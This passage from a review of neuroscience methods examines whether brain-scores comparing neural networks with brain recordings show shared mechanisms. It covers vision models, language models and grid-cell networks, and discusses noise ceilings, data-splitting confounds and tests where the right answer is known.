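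A high brain-score does not establish a match in geometry. System C, which has one of system A's units doubled, is perfectly predictable from A, yet its RSA with A is 0.5. A high score also does not establish a shared mechanism, since the regression can pick out the useful part of a network and give the rest almost no weight. Muzellec and Kar used their reverse regressions to separate "common" units, which are predictable from the monkey's cells, from "unique" ones, which are not, and found that only the common units were relevant to behaviour.

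Kubilius and colleagues built CORnet-S, a small network with four areas named after those of the monkey's visual system and with recurrent connections, through which an area processes its own output again. It had the highest Brain-Score at the time, and recurrence was the main predictor of the score among the circuit variants they tried. This is evidence that recurrence helps networks of this kind predict the neural recordings. Before using the score to infer recurrence in an unknown system, researchers would need to test that method on systems whose design is known.

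### Tests with a known right answer

Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) ran such a test in *System Identification of Neural Systems*. They first scored a range of convolutional networks and transformers on the monkey recordings in Brain-Score. The scores were close despite the networks' very different designs, with a standard deviation of 0.021 for the visual area V2, 0.023 for V4 and 0.016 for the inferior temporal cortex. The exception was the primary visual cortex, where networks built to imitate its known properties clearly did better. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues had reported a similar result for nine networks and human brain scans in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*.

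If different designs get similar brain-scores, either they are equally good models of the brain or the method cannot tell them apart. To find out which, Han and colleagues used a network in place of the brain. They recorded 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and tried to predict their activity from six candidate networks. One candidate had the same design as the target, usually with different starting weights, and should have predicted the target best every time.

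The network with the same design as the target scored highest for most layers, but for several layers of three targets, a network of another design had a higher median score. In one case, the target was ResNet18, which has no recurrent connections, and the recurrent network CORnet-S scored higher. A researcher with only the scores would have concluded that the target was recurrent.

These conditions were easier than those of any real experiment, because the targets had no noise and the right answer was among the candidates. When Han and colleagues removed the matching design from the candidates and asked only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer, the scores of the two families overlapped at many layers. CKA identified the right design for every target in the first test, but it also did not reliably separate the two families.

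Some of the failure also comes from the choice of images, and better ones would reduce it. Pictures of textures and noise, which Brain-Score used for the early visual areas, distinguished the designs less well than realistic pictures did, even at early layers.

These experiments are from 2023, but newer work with realistic noise suggests the same conclusion. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, used human judgements instead of recordings. In each trial, a person had seen three pictures and chosen the odd one out. They fitted a linear transformation to each of 20 vision models to predict 4.5 million of these choices, then adjusted the randomness of each model's answers to match that of people. Next, they used one model to generate artificial choices, fitted all 20 models to those choices from scratch, and checked which model best predicted new artificial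 choices.

The model that had generated the choices scored highest less than half of the time with 100,000 trials, and less than 80% of the time with 4.2 million. Guessing would identify the right model 5% of the time, so the method is informative. But its errors were systematic, and a version of CLIP trained to match pictures with captions often scored highest when another model had generated the choices. Giving every model the same number of fitted weights did not help.

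The flexible fit was largely why the right model was hard to identify. Models whose geometry had to change most to fit the human choices were the hardest to identify, because the transformation had removed much of what set them apart. Stricter fits made the right model easier to identify, but all the models then predicted people's choices less accurately. Avitan and Golan stress that brain recordings could behave differently because they are continuous and come from many sites at once, so the 80% figure is not an error rate for brain-scores.

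A low score can also mislead. Grant, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Use case determines the validity of neural systems comparisons*, trained networks on one task until they produced identical outputs. The networks' representations scored as similar or dissimilar under RSA depending on the size of the random starting weights. The low scores reflected real internal differences, but a researcher who took them to mean that the networks performed different functions would have been wrong.

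### More dimensions, higher scores

Using more dimensions can raise a network's encoding score. Suppose that natural images vary along 100 equally important directions and that a brain area encodes ten of them. A network that encodes ten directions chosen at random will share one with the brain area on average, and so explain about 10% of the area's variance. A network that encodes 80 random directions will explain about 80%, though its directions were also chosen without regard to the brain. The extra directions don't lower the score, because the regression can give no weight to those the brain area lacks, provided there are enough images to fit the weights.

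Elmoznino and Bonner (2024), in *High-performing neural network models of visual cortex benefit from high latent dimensionality*, asked whether real networks behave this way. They measured effective dimensionality, which counts directions in proportion to their variance. With variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$, the usual formula is

$$\mathrm{ED}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

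Three directions with equal variance give 3. Two directions with 90% and 10% of the variance give only 1.2.

Elmoznino and Bonner compared 568 layers of convolutional networks and found that layers with higher effective dimensionality better predicted activity in monkey inferior temporal cortex and in human brain scans. The trend remained after they controlled for layer depth and the number of weights in the network. They tested the predictions on new images, so simple overfitting does not explain the trend.

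A high score can come from alignment, when a network's main directions match the brain's, or from dimensionality, when the network has so many directions that some are bound to fit. The score alone doesn't show which is responsible. The reverse regression, which predicts the network from the recordings, can help because it will do poorly if the network has many directions that the brain lacks.

High dimensionality may still be a real similarity between networks and the brain. Elmoznino and Bonner found that networks with more dimensions were also better at learning new categories, an ability that is useful to an animal. Their measure can only be compared between networks of similar design, and Avitan and Golan note that other researchers dispute the link between dimensionality and how well a network predicts brain activity.

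In 2024, two position papers criticized the whole method more harshly. In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About The Brain?*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues call the method overused and ask for a wider range of tests. Its companion, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, argues that neuroscientists never settled what makes a model good, but adopted predictive accuracy as a stand-in and then overfitted to it. Both papers start from a case in which the most predictive models disagreed with key properties of the neural circuit they were supposed to explain. This case shows that a model can have the highest score and still be wrong about the circuit, though a single case cannot show how often that happens.

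### When the noise ceiling is too low

The ceiling in step 5 is an estimate, and an estimate that is too low inflates the score. Maier and colleagues, including Schrimpf, derived formulas for the common ways of estimating the ceiling and checked them against simulations and three sets of human brain data.

The split-half method works well when one person sees the same images many times under the same conditions. Problems arise when researchers use different people as the repetitions, as they often do with films and stories that each person watches or hears once. A common estimate then correlates one person's responses with the average of everyone else's. But people differ in anatomy, so the same spot in two brains can carry a different mixture of signals. The average of other people's responses can't adjust to one person's mixture, but an encoding model can because it has separate weights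 for each person.

For example, suppose a site in one person follows a single signal without noise, and the average over the other people is an equal mixture of that signal and an unrelated one. The site and the average correlate at 0.71. The true ceiling is 1, so a model with a correlation of 0.60 should score 0.60. With 0.71 as the ceiling, it scores 0.85.

Schrimpf and colleagues introduced another method in 2021. It uses regression to predict one person's recordings from the other people's, then extrapolates to an unlimited number of people. The method allows for different mixtures, but in the simulations its ceiling estimates were also too low with recordings of realistic length. Maier and colleagues suggest this as a reason some published models score above their ceilings, which should be impossible.

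Repetitions that share noise, such as slow drift within one scanning session, cause the opposite error. The estimate then counts the shared noise as signal, which raises the ceiling and lowers the score. Differences between sessions can lower the ceiling even with a single person, since a picture seen for the tenth time may not evoke the response it did at first.

When researchers have only a lower limit for the ceiling, Maier and colleagues recommend reporting an interval instead of a single score. The interval runs from the raw correlation to the correlation divided by that limit, capped at 1. In the example, it is 0.60 to 0.85, with the true value at the bottom. Many differences between models are smaller than this. A wrong ceiling does not by itself change the ranking of models tested on the same site, since every model's correlation is divided by the same number. But it does affect comparisons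 between datasets and any claim that a model has explained nearly everything there is to explain.

### The case for benchmarks

Schrimpf et al. (2020) defend benchmarks by arguing that a single experiment is too easy for a model to satisfy. A laboratory can build a model for its own data and never learn that it fails on other laboratories' data. If many laboratories pool their results, one model has to account for all of them. They hope this will push researchers towards models of a whole domain, such as vision.

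The strength of this argument is that the predictions can fail. A network has to predict responses to images not used in the fit, and some networks do much worse than others. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* found that the best models reached 90% of the accuracy with which one mouse's responses predict another's, compared with 56% for VGG16, a network used in earlier studies. The better models were shallower, took in low-resolution images and learned without labels. These properties are plausible for a mouse, which has poor eyesight and isn't taught the names of objects. Researchers can learn much more from a gap of that size than from the gaps of 0.02 between leading models of monkey vision.

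Accurate prediction also has practical uses that do not depend on mechanism. For example, researchers have used encoding models to design images that drive chosen cells in the visual cortex. But *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) reports that strong predictive performance does not ensure that a model can control neurons, and that highly accurate models varied dramatically in this ability. An image designed to drive a cell can be very different from the natural images used to score the model.

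### Other brains as the standard

A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without knowing what another brain would score. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes making this comparison the standard. In Turing's original test, a machine passes if people cannot tell its conversation from a human's. In the new version, a model must match the behaviour of people or animals, and its internal activity must resemble a brain's at least as closely as one brain's resembles another's.

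To apply the test, a researcher chooses a measure and computes two sets of distances:

$$\Delta_{\text{organism}}=\{M(X_i,X_j):i\ne j\},\qquad \Delta_{\text{model}}=\{M(X_m,X_i)\}$$

The first set compares the animals $X_i$ with each other, and the second compares the model $X_m$ with each animal. The model passes if a statistical test finds no systematic difference between the two sets. Each measure gives a different test, so a model can pass with linear regression and fail with RSA.

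By this standard, models have little room to improve on some benchmarks. Feather and colleagues estimate that models reach about 90% of the similarity between animals on the widely used recordings from monkey inferior temporal cortex, and come similarly close on brain scans of people viewing natural scenes. Models are far behind on other data, such as recordings from monkey dorsomedial frontal cortex during a task that involved predicting what would happen next.

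Feather and colleagues also use the comparison to answer Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers, who had argued that networks predict the inferior temporal cortex largely because of the images' backgrounds, which should not matter for recognising objects. Feather's group replies that the cortex itself responds to more than an object's category, so a good model should too. This is a fair defence of the score as a measure of what the area encodes, but it also implies that the score does not isolate object recognition.

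The test may find no difference only because there were too few animals to detect one. Recordings from two monkeys provide only one pair to compare the model with. Regression can also favour the model, because a network provides thousands of noiseless units as predictors, while a brain provides a limited number of noisy measurements.

Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, ran this kind of comparison on 47 vision models and ten people who had watched about 1,100 three-second videos in a scanner. The best models matched or exceeded the similarity between people in almost every visual region with linear regression, but not with RSA. Several very different models were also statistically indistinguishable from the best one in most regions.

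Höfling and colleagues therefore added a requirement. A region of one person's brain resembles some regions of another person's brain more than others, and a model of that region should show the same pattern. The following numbers are invented for illustration.

| Compared with another person's | Early visual area | Middle area | Motion area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual area of a brain | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
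| Layer of model 1 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Layer of model 2 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |

Both models match the early visual area as well as a brain does, but model 2 matches every other area almost equally well, which no early visual area does. In the real data, these patterns of similarity between areas were very stable from person to person, and even top-ranked models often failed to reproduce them. Models with equivalent ordinary scores differed sharply in how well they reproduced them. This test concerns relations between regions, so passing it would still not show that a model computes its responses as the brain does. But current models can fail it, and the regression scores no longer provide such a test on this dataset.

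### Maps that work between animals

Another repair is to change the map. If unrestricted linear regression is too flexible and one-to-one matching of units too strict, comparisons between animals can show how much flexibility is right. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani and colleagues look for the strictest set of maps that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. They then use the same maps, in both directions, to compare a model with the animals.

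Thobani and colleagues began with copies of one network trained from different starting weights. Each nonlinear step disrupts the linear match between such copies, as it did for the two copies of AlexNet, so they built a map that undoes the step, applies a linear map, and then repeats the step. This map predicted the copies better than ordinary regression did and also distinguished their layers better. An approximate version improved predictions between mice but made no difference in human scans, perhaps because each measurement averages over too many cells.

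The most surprising result was about strictness. To measure how well a map separates brain areas, they used

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different animals, and $b$ the average dissimilarity between different areas. Suppose a flexible map gives $a=0.3$ and $b=0.6$, so $s$ is 0.5. A very strict map might find everything dissimilar, with $a=0.8$ and $b=0.9$, so $s$ falls to 0.11. Soft matching, which pairs single units, did worse than regression for this reason in the networks, the mice and the people.

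Thobani and colleagues conclude that there is no inherent trade-off between predicting accurately and identifying the right mechanism. Avitan and Golan did find a trade-off, but they tested something different. A method that can distinguish one visual area from another might still fail to identify which of 20 vision models produced some data, since the models may differ less than the areas do. Thobani and colleagues' result with layers and areas is encouraging, but it does not solve the problem of choosing between models.

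Fitting in both directions helped with that problem in at least one case. Some networks arrange their units on a sheet so that neighbours respond similarly, as cells in the cortex do. Regression from model to brain gave these networks about the same scores as ordinary ones, but regression from brain to model gave them clearly higher scores. Regression from brain to model may work less well when a recording covers only a few cells, which Thobani and colleagues list as a question for further work.

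### What larger models and more recordings change

*Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested whether scores become more informative as models and datasets grow. It used more than 600 models and eight brain datasets, including electrode recordings from monkeys, human brain scans and recordings from the scalp. Training on more images, with more computation, raised the scores at first, but the gains levelled off on every dataset.

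Differences between designs shrank as training increased. CORnet-S did well with little training while transformers lagged, but some transformers overtook it with much more. So the advantage of a brain-like design in 2019 was at least partly an advantage in learning from limited data. The gaps could have shrunk because large networks converge on similar representations, or because the score cannot detect the differences that remain. The known-answer tests make the second explanation hard to dismiss.

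Training the networks on brain recordings raised their scores only a little. For one transformer, the average score rose from 0.529 to 0.535, while its accuracy at classifying images fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The gains carried over to other datasets, including some made with other recording methods, which suggests that the network had learned something about visual responses in general.

Fitting the regression to more recordings raised scores the most, with the network itself unchanged. For four of the datasets, the fitted curves reach a perfect score when extrapolated far beyond the data. The same network can therefore score low or high depending on how many images researchers showed in the scanner. Gokce and colleagues, whose group helps run Brain-Score, state that better prediction alone does not establish that a model shares the brain's mechanism.

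## Language models and the brain: from prediction to claims of shared computation

In language research, a high brain-score led to an influential claim about mechanism. In *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Martin Schrimpf, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues tested 43 models on three sets of brain recordings from people who read or heard English. GPT2-XL scored highest, and on one dataset it explained 100% of the variance that the noise ceiling allowed.

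However, the ceiling was low. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) used part of the same dataset with a ceiling of 0.32. A model with a raw correlation of 0.32 gets a perfect score, although it explains only about 10% of the variance in the measured responses (0.32² = 0.10). Schrimpf and colleagues also estimated their ceiling by extrapolating across people, a method that Maier and colleagues later found sets ceilings too low.

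Models that were better at predicting the next word of a text also predicted brain activity better. Models that read only from left to right, such as GPT-2, did better than models such as BERT, which learn to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. Schrimpf and colleagues inferred from these two patterns that the brain's language system may also work by predicting the next word. Models with random weights also scored surprisingly well, which led to speculation that the transformer design makes a network's computations more brain-like even before training.

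The inference about next-word prediction assumes that the score reflects language processing and that next-word prediction is the reason for the match. Critics have challenged both assumptions.

### Useful features instead of a shared goal

In *Predictive coding or just feature discovery?* (2024), Richard Antonello and Alexander Huth challenged the second step. To predict the next word in varied text, a model has to learn features of grammar, topic and word meaning. These features are useful for many tasks, and a brain needs them to understand a story whether or not it is predicting the next word. On this account, models that predict text better also predict brain activity better because both abilities depend on how many useful features a model has learned.

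Antonello and Huth accept the correlation but dispute its cause. They found it themselves in people who each listened to five hours of stories, as the neuroscientist Samuel Nastase points out in *Open reviews* (2025), a page of his reviews of other researchers' papers.

The two accounts imply different outcomes for a model that gets better at predicting words without learning more of what a listener needs. If the shared goal produces the match, the brain-score should keep rising. But according to *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, a review of 25 scanner studies by López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), Eghbal Hosseini and colleagues found that it levelled off. Their models came close to the maximum score after training on 100 million words, an amount that a child could realistically encounter, and further gains in next-word prediction did not improve the match.

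*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) compared how well different layers of language models match brain scans of people listening to stories in Mandarin, English or French. It also measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word. If prediction explained the match between models and brains, surprisal should help to explain why some layers score higher than others, but it did not reproduce that pattern.

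The brain may still predict upcoming words. People read unexpected words more slowly, and a word that does not fit its sentence evokes a distinctive electrical response in the brain, first described in 1980. But this evidence comes from experiments that control how predictable each word is, and a high brain-score adds little to it.

### Timing and position in the recordings

The first step of the inference, from the score to language processing, depended on how researchers divided the data. In *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the three datasets used in the 2021 study.

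| Dataset | People | Material | Recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, experiment 1 | 9 | 96 written passages, 384 sentences | One scan after each sentence |
| Pereira, experiment 2 | 6 | 72 written passages, 243 sentences | One scan after each sentence |
| Fedorenko | 5 | 52 separate written sentences of eight words | 97 electrodes on the brain, one response per word |
| Blank | 5 | 8 spoken stories | One scan every two seconds |

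Earlier studies of these data, including that of Schrimpf and colleagues, randomly split the recordings into a training set, used to fit the encoding model, and a test set. But a scanner's signal changes slowly, so scans taken close together resemble each other whatever the person is reading. If sentence 3 of a passage is in the test set while sentences 2 and 4 are in the training set, a regression can do well on sentence 3 by predicting a signal similar to that of its neighbours. This is easy with GPT2-XL because it receives the earlier sentences of the passage as context, which makes its activations for neighbouring sentences similar too.

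To measure the size of this effect, Feghhi and colleagues built predictors that contain no information about language. They gave each sentence a code similar to those of nearby sentences in its passage but unrelated to those of sentences in other passages. With shuffled data, these codes predicted the Pereira scans better than GPT2-XL did.

The researchers then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's success simple predictors could account for:

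$$\Omega=1-\frac{R^2_{\text{both}}-R^2_{\text{simple}}}{R^2_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $R^2$ is the share of variance explained in held-out recordings. If the language model alone explains 10%, the simple predictors explain 9%, and both together explain 11%, then adding the language model to the simple predictors gains only 2 percentage points. The simple predictors therefore account for the other 8 of the language model's 10 points, or 80% of what it explains.

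| Dataset | Shuffled data: timing codes | Unshuffled data: length and position | Unshuffled data: length, position and single words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira, experiment 1 | 81.5% | 39.1% | 81.2% |
| Pereira, experiment 2 | 62.7% | 60.7% | 90.1% |
| Fedorenko | 56.8% | 81.6% (word position only) | not tested |
| Blank | codes scored 103.6 times as high as GPT2-XL | GPT2-XL at chance | GPT2-XL at chance |

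The first column of percentages may overstate the role of slow drift in the Pereira data. Sentences in one passage share a topic, so the timing codes would also capture any brain response to that topic. But if timing codes can beat a model's score, the score is poor evidence that the model processes language as people do.

Putting each passage entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set removes the shortcut. It also reversed the ranking of GPT2-XL's layers on the Pereira data. The early and late layers predicted the scans best when the data were shuffled, but the middle layers did when passages were kept whole. The layer scores from the two methods correlated at −0.93 in the first experiment and −0.76 in the second.

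Using whole passages, Feghhi and colleagues could also explain why untrained models do well. An untrained GPT2-XL gives each position in a text its own random code, so sentences at the same place in different passages get similar activations. One of the network's fixed rules also makes activations slightly positive on average, so when the researchers added them up over a sentence, the total grew with the number of words. Sentence length and position accounted for 98.4% of what the untrained model explained in the first Pereira experiment and all of it in the second. These scores therefore don't support the idea that the transformer design is brain-like.

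For the trained model, the largest increase came from giving each content word the same code in every sentence. Further predictors for word senses and sentence structure raised the share to 89.9% and 97.8%. Word meanings are part of language, so a real match between model and brain remains. But most of it can be reproduced from little more than word codes and the position and length of each sentence, with almost none of the context processing that distinguishes GPT2-XL from older models.

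Hadidi, Feghhi, Song and colleagues extended the analysis to more models and methods in *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains* (2025). With unshuffled data from the 2021 study, the advantage of GPT-style models over BERT-style models effectively disappeared, and so did the correlation between brain-scores and next-word prediction. They also found that the method of extracting a model's activations can favour one class of models.

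Nastase agrees with the criticism of shuffling but warns against extending it to the whole field. He checked other studies and found that most kept neighbouring recordings together or tested on new stories. Charlotte Caucheteux and Jean-Rémi King had also found the correlation with next-word prediction in much larger samples, with scans of 100 people and magnetic recordings of 95. Nastase suspects the three datasets are unusual, because they are small and most of the material is short or simplified. The reanalysis also used only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to strings of made-up words, and an area that responds strongly to every sentence has little variation for a language model to predict.

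Hadidi and colleagues acknowledge that many studies avoid these pitfalls. Their results remove the 2021 data's apparent support for the claim that language models and the brain share a goal, but they do not show that language models fail to predict brain activity in better data.

### Four tests for a stronger claim

*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) sets out a framework of four tests, called L-PACT, that researchers should apply before claiming more than prediction. Jia reserves "alignment" for a correspondence that passes all four.

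| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Predictive | Predict new recordings better than simple features and every control |
| Relational | Relate to the recording sites in the same pattern as a brain site does, and more closely than any control |
| Mechanism stripping | Predict less well after the researcher removes one kind of information, especially for the brain signal that matches it |
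| Reliability | Come close enough to the agreement between repeated brain measurements |

The controls include random numbers with the same slow drift as the model's activations, the activations shifted in time, and activations for text with its words in the wrong order. A comparison counts as alignment only if it passes every test:

$$G=g_1\,g_2\,g_3\,g_4\,c\,\rho$$

Each factor is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The first four stand for the tests, $c$ for beating the controls and $\rho$ for replication across recordings. One failure makes the product 0, so a high prediction score can't compensate for failing the relational test.

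Jia applied the tests to six language models with up to 1.7 billion weights and three datasets: Brain Treebank (electrode recordings from 10 people), Podcast ECoG (electrode recordings from 9) and MEG-MASC (magnetic recordings from 11). Looser rules would have produced many positive results.

| Looser rule | Comparisons that meet it | Comparisons that pass the full test |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions correlate positively with the recordings | 35 of 138 | 0 |
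| The model beats simple features, ignoring the other controls | 196 of 414 | 0 |
| The pattern over sites is positively similar to a brain's | 1,224 of 2,304 | 0 |
| Removing information lowers the score | 2,710 of 4,320 | 0 |
| The model reaches a quarter of the brain-to-brain ceiling | 809 of 2,304 | 0 |

Jia then combined the evidence into 146 final comparisons. None passed any of the four tests, and Jia classified all 146 as explained by the controls.

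Jia added positive controls to check that suitable data could pass the tests. Artificial data with a planted signal passed all four. When one Brain Treebank recording run replaced the model and was compared with another run, it passed the relational test on all nine summary measures. When one person's Podcast ECoG recordings replaced the model and were compared with another person's, they passed on none of the nine. Simple signals such as the start of a word were detectable in Brain Treebank and MEG-MASC.

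### How much the negative result shows

The low raw scores are the main reason for caution. Three quarters of the predictions did not correlate positively with the recordings. In the mechanism test, the models' average score before any information was removed was 0.02 for Brain Treebank, about 0 for MEG-MASC and −0.01 for Podcast ECoG. When a model predicts almost nothing, a control has little predictive success to explain. By contrast, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported in 2022 that a language model could predict electrode recordings from people listening to a podcast, and Nastase lists that work among the studies that did not shuffle their data. Jia used processed recordings and stored model activations, so some of the signal may have been lost before the tests began.

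The positive controls do not settle this. The planted signal shows that the calculations work, and the brain-to-brain comparisons show that some of the recordings are reliable. But on real recordings, Jia showed only basic features, such as word timing and loudness, to be predictive. A control with a known response to word meaning would have been more informative. Also, the models' results on the relational test come entirely from MEG-MASC, while its brain-to-brain controls come from the other two datasets.

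The 146 final comparisons provide less evidence than 146 independent tests would. MEG-MASC supplied 134 of them, which reuse the same recordings with different models, brain regions and time windows. After all the requirements for complete data were applied, each dataset had only one independent unit for estimating how the models' results vary. Jia acknowledges this, and acknowledges that larger models might do better.

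Requiring a model to beat the best control is also strict. If a model and eight controls were equally good and their scores differed only through independent noise, the model would come first one time in nine. Even a model with a small real advantage would often lose to a control whose score was raised by noise. When Jia used the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of the 414 predictive comparisons and 435 of the 2,304 relational ones passed, though still none passed everything. Some controls also keep real linguistic information. Text in the wrong order still contains its words, so a model that loses to this control may still share word meanings with the brain.

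L-PACT is more useful for setting a standard of evidence than for judging language models. It shows that a researcher can get hundreds of favourable-looking numbers from data that the models barely predict.

### Removing the match from a language model

If the match with the brain were incidental, a language model should be able to lose it without performing worse. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using versions of BERT, GPT-2 and Llama and brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six people reading stories from a radio programme.

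They fine-tuned each model to keep predicting words in the same text, while a second output was trained to predict the brain scans from the model's activations. They reversed the learning signal from this second output, so the model changed in ways that made the scans harder to predict. The control models went through the same procedure with the scans in the wrong order, so there was no real link between text and brain activity to remove.

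Merlin and Toneva compared the models on more than 200 datasets that test skills such as identifying parts of speech or working out what a pronoun refers to. They included only participants for whom the procedure had lowered the brain-score without significantly changing word prediction. For BERT and the *Harry Potter* scans, this left six of the eight participants.

Models that had lost their match with the brain did worse overall. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama with both sets of scans. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance with the *Harry Potter* scans (p = 0.055), and the results with the radio stories were inconsistent because the procedure had removed less of the match. Models trained to predict the scans better outperformed the controls in every setting, but not always the original model.

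This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the match and observed the effect. Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. But a reader's brain scans contain information about word meanings and grammar. Training a model to remove everything that predicts the scans will also tend to remove this information, and a model without it should do worse on language tests. Antonello and Huth's account predicts the same result even if the brain and the model compute nothing in the same way.

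The scrambled scans control for the effects of the training procedure but not for the amount of linguistic information removed. A further control could use fixed word codes in place of scans to remove a comparable amount of information about word meanings. If removing the match with the brain did more damage than this control, the case for something specific to the brain would be stronger.

### What survives stricter controls

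Other studies find a match that sentence position and single words do not fully explain. López-Cardona and colleagues review one in which Merlin and Toneva controlled for information about individual words and for accuracy at predicting the next word, and some of the match in language areas remained. They also review a study by Lin and colleagues, who compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size. With this control, the advantage of larger models shrank or even reversed, so their higher scores are weak evidence that they process language more as people do.

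Training itself affects brain scores. In *Training-Driven Representational Geometry Modularization Predicts Brain Alignment in Language Models*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) followed the Pythia models through training, using scans of five people reading 1,000 sentences from an experiment on driving activity in the brain's language areas. The scores rose in every language area as training progressed. The sentences and each model's size stayed the same, so neither can explain the rise. Liu and colleagues say it is still unclear whether such matches reflect "deep functional homology", which here can't mean common descent, or a shared sensitivity to simple statistics.

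The training also has to involve language. Parra gave the sentences from the second Pereira experiment to protein models, which had the same design as the language models and had also learned to fill in missing parts of sequences, and found no match with the brain. But when Parra removed the language models' codes for word position, their brain-scores fell by up to 0.4. The match could depend on grammar or on a simple signal of position, because removing the codes disrupts both.

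The strongest evidence for shared content comes from *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025), which used brain scans of 17 people who saw 180 concepts as sentences, pictures and clouds of related words. The researchers measured how consistently each small brain region responded to a concept across the three forms. Language models predicted activity better in the more consistent regions, even where the response to language was weak. The concepts appeared in random order, so a sentence's position in a passage can't explain the result. Responses that persist from sentences to pictures probably reflect what the concepts mean to people, and the models contain information related to that meaning.

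The match also holds across languages. In *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts*, the models significantly predicted brain activity in all three languages. The paper nevertheless describes the match as "less informative about shared computational mechanisms" than researchers had thought.

The evidence indicates that trained language models contain information from which a fitted map can predict part of a person's brain activity during language comprehension. This information is mainly about word meanings and, to a smaller extent, context. The evidence does not establish that the brain and the model share the objective of predicting the next word, or that they process sentences through the same steps.

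## From matched representations to matched mechanisms

The claim that two systems process sentences through the same steps is about their mechanisms, meaning their parts, what each part does, and how the parts together produce the behaviour. Different mechanisms can give identical answers. Suppose a network has to decide whether a list of ten whole numbers, each from 1 to 10, contains every number once. It can sort the list and compare the result with 1, 2, 3 and so on. It can also look for duplicates, because ten such numbers without duplicates must include them all. Both methods are always right, so one cannot tell from the answers alone which one a network uses.

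Matching representations are better evidence than matching answers, since they come from inside the system. Research on navigation shows how far that evidence goes.

### Networks that developed grid cells

Each grid cell in a rat's entorhinal cortex fires when the rat is at any corner of a lattice of equal triangles covering the floor. The cells form groups called modules, and the lattices within a module have the same spacing and orientation and differ only by a shift. The review *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (Dorrell and Whittington, 2026) finds strong evidence that these cells support path integration, which is keeping track of one's position by adding up one's own movements. For example, deleting one type of receptor from the entorhinal cortex of mice disrupted their grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration.

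In 2018 two groups reported that networks trained on path integration developed grid-like units. One group, Andrea Banino and colleagues, wrote that such units "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate". In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023) found that Banino's units were no more grid-like than smoothed noise, and that the other group's units formed square lattices. But when they trained a simpler recurrent network and prevented its units from having negative activity, many units developed regular hexagonal grids.

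If training on path integration is enough to produce grid cells, the task could explain why brains have them. This argument infers a shared objective from a match between units, so it matters what the networks learned to do. As a simulated animal wandered around a square room, the network received the animal's starting position and velocity and had to report its current position through output units that imitated place cells. Sorscher and colleagues gave each output a centre-surround profile, with activity around one spot and inhibition in a ring outside it.

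Their theory explains why this produces grids. Let $P$ be the table of desired outputs, with one row per position, and let $g$ be one hidden unit's activity at each position. The best $g$ solves

$$\min_g\ \lVert P-gg^\top P\rVert^2+c(g),\qquad g^\top g=1$$

The first term is the error in reconstructing the outputs from this unit, and $c(g)$ penalises negative activity. The error term favours the leading principal components of the outputs, which are waves across the room. The penalty then favours combining three waves whose directions differ by 60 degrees, which sum to a hexagonal lattice.

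The output profile determines which waves lead. If the centre and surround are bell-shaped, with widths $a$ and $b$ and the same total, a wave of frequency $k$ has strength

$$f(k)=e^{-a^2k^2/2}-e^{-b^2k^2/2},\qquad\text{with its peak at}\quad k^2=\frac{2\ln(b^2/a^2)}{b^2-a^2}$$

For a centre of 12 cm and a surround of 24 cm, the strongest wave is about 78 cm long, and doubling both widths doubles that length. Without the surround, the second term disappears and the strength is greatest at $k=0$, which is uniform activity. The calculation does not involve the animal's movement.

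### Eleven thousand networks and a reply

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (*No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, 2022) tested how often networks trained to path-integrate develop grid-like units. They trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated room 2.2 metres square, varying the architecture, training method and outputs. A network passed the navigation test if its position error was below 10 cm. The grid test was lenient, requiring only one unit to score above a threshold. Most networks learned to navigate, but few had even one such unit.

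| What the network had to output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| The position as coordinates | None |
| Place cells with a plain bell-shaped response | None beyond what smoothed noise gives |
| Centre minus surround, with the two heights varied | Rare; in a dense search, 1 run of 1,086 beat the typical scores of the next row |
| Centre minus surround, each scaled to the same total | Yes, at suitable widths |
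| The same, with varied widths and several fields per cell | None |

The networks in the last row have the most realistic place cells in one respect, since real place cells have fields of different sizes and many have more than one field. These networks still located the animal accurately. Where grids did appear, their spacing followed the width the researchers chose for the outputs. Almost every network had only one grid module, while a rodent has several, each with a spacing about 1.4 times that of the one before.

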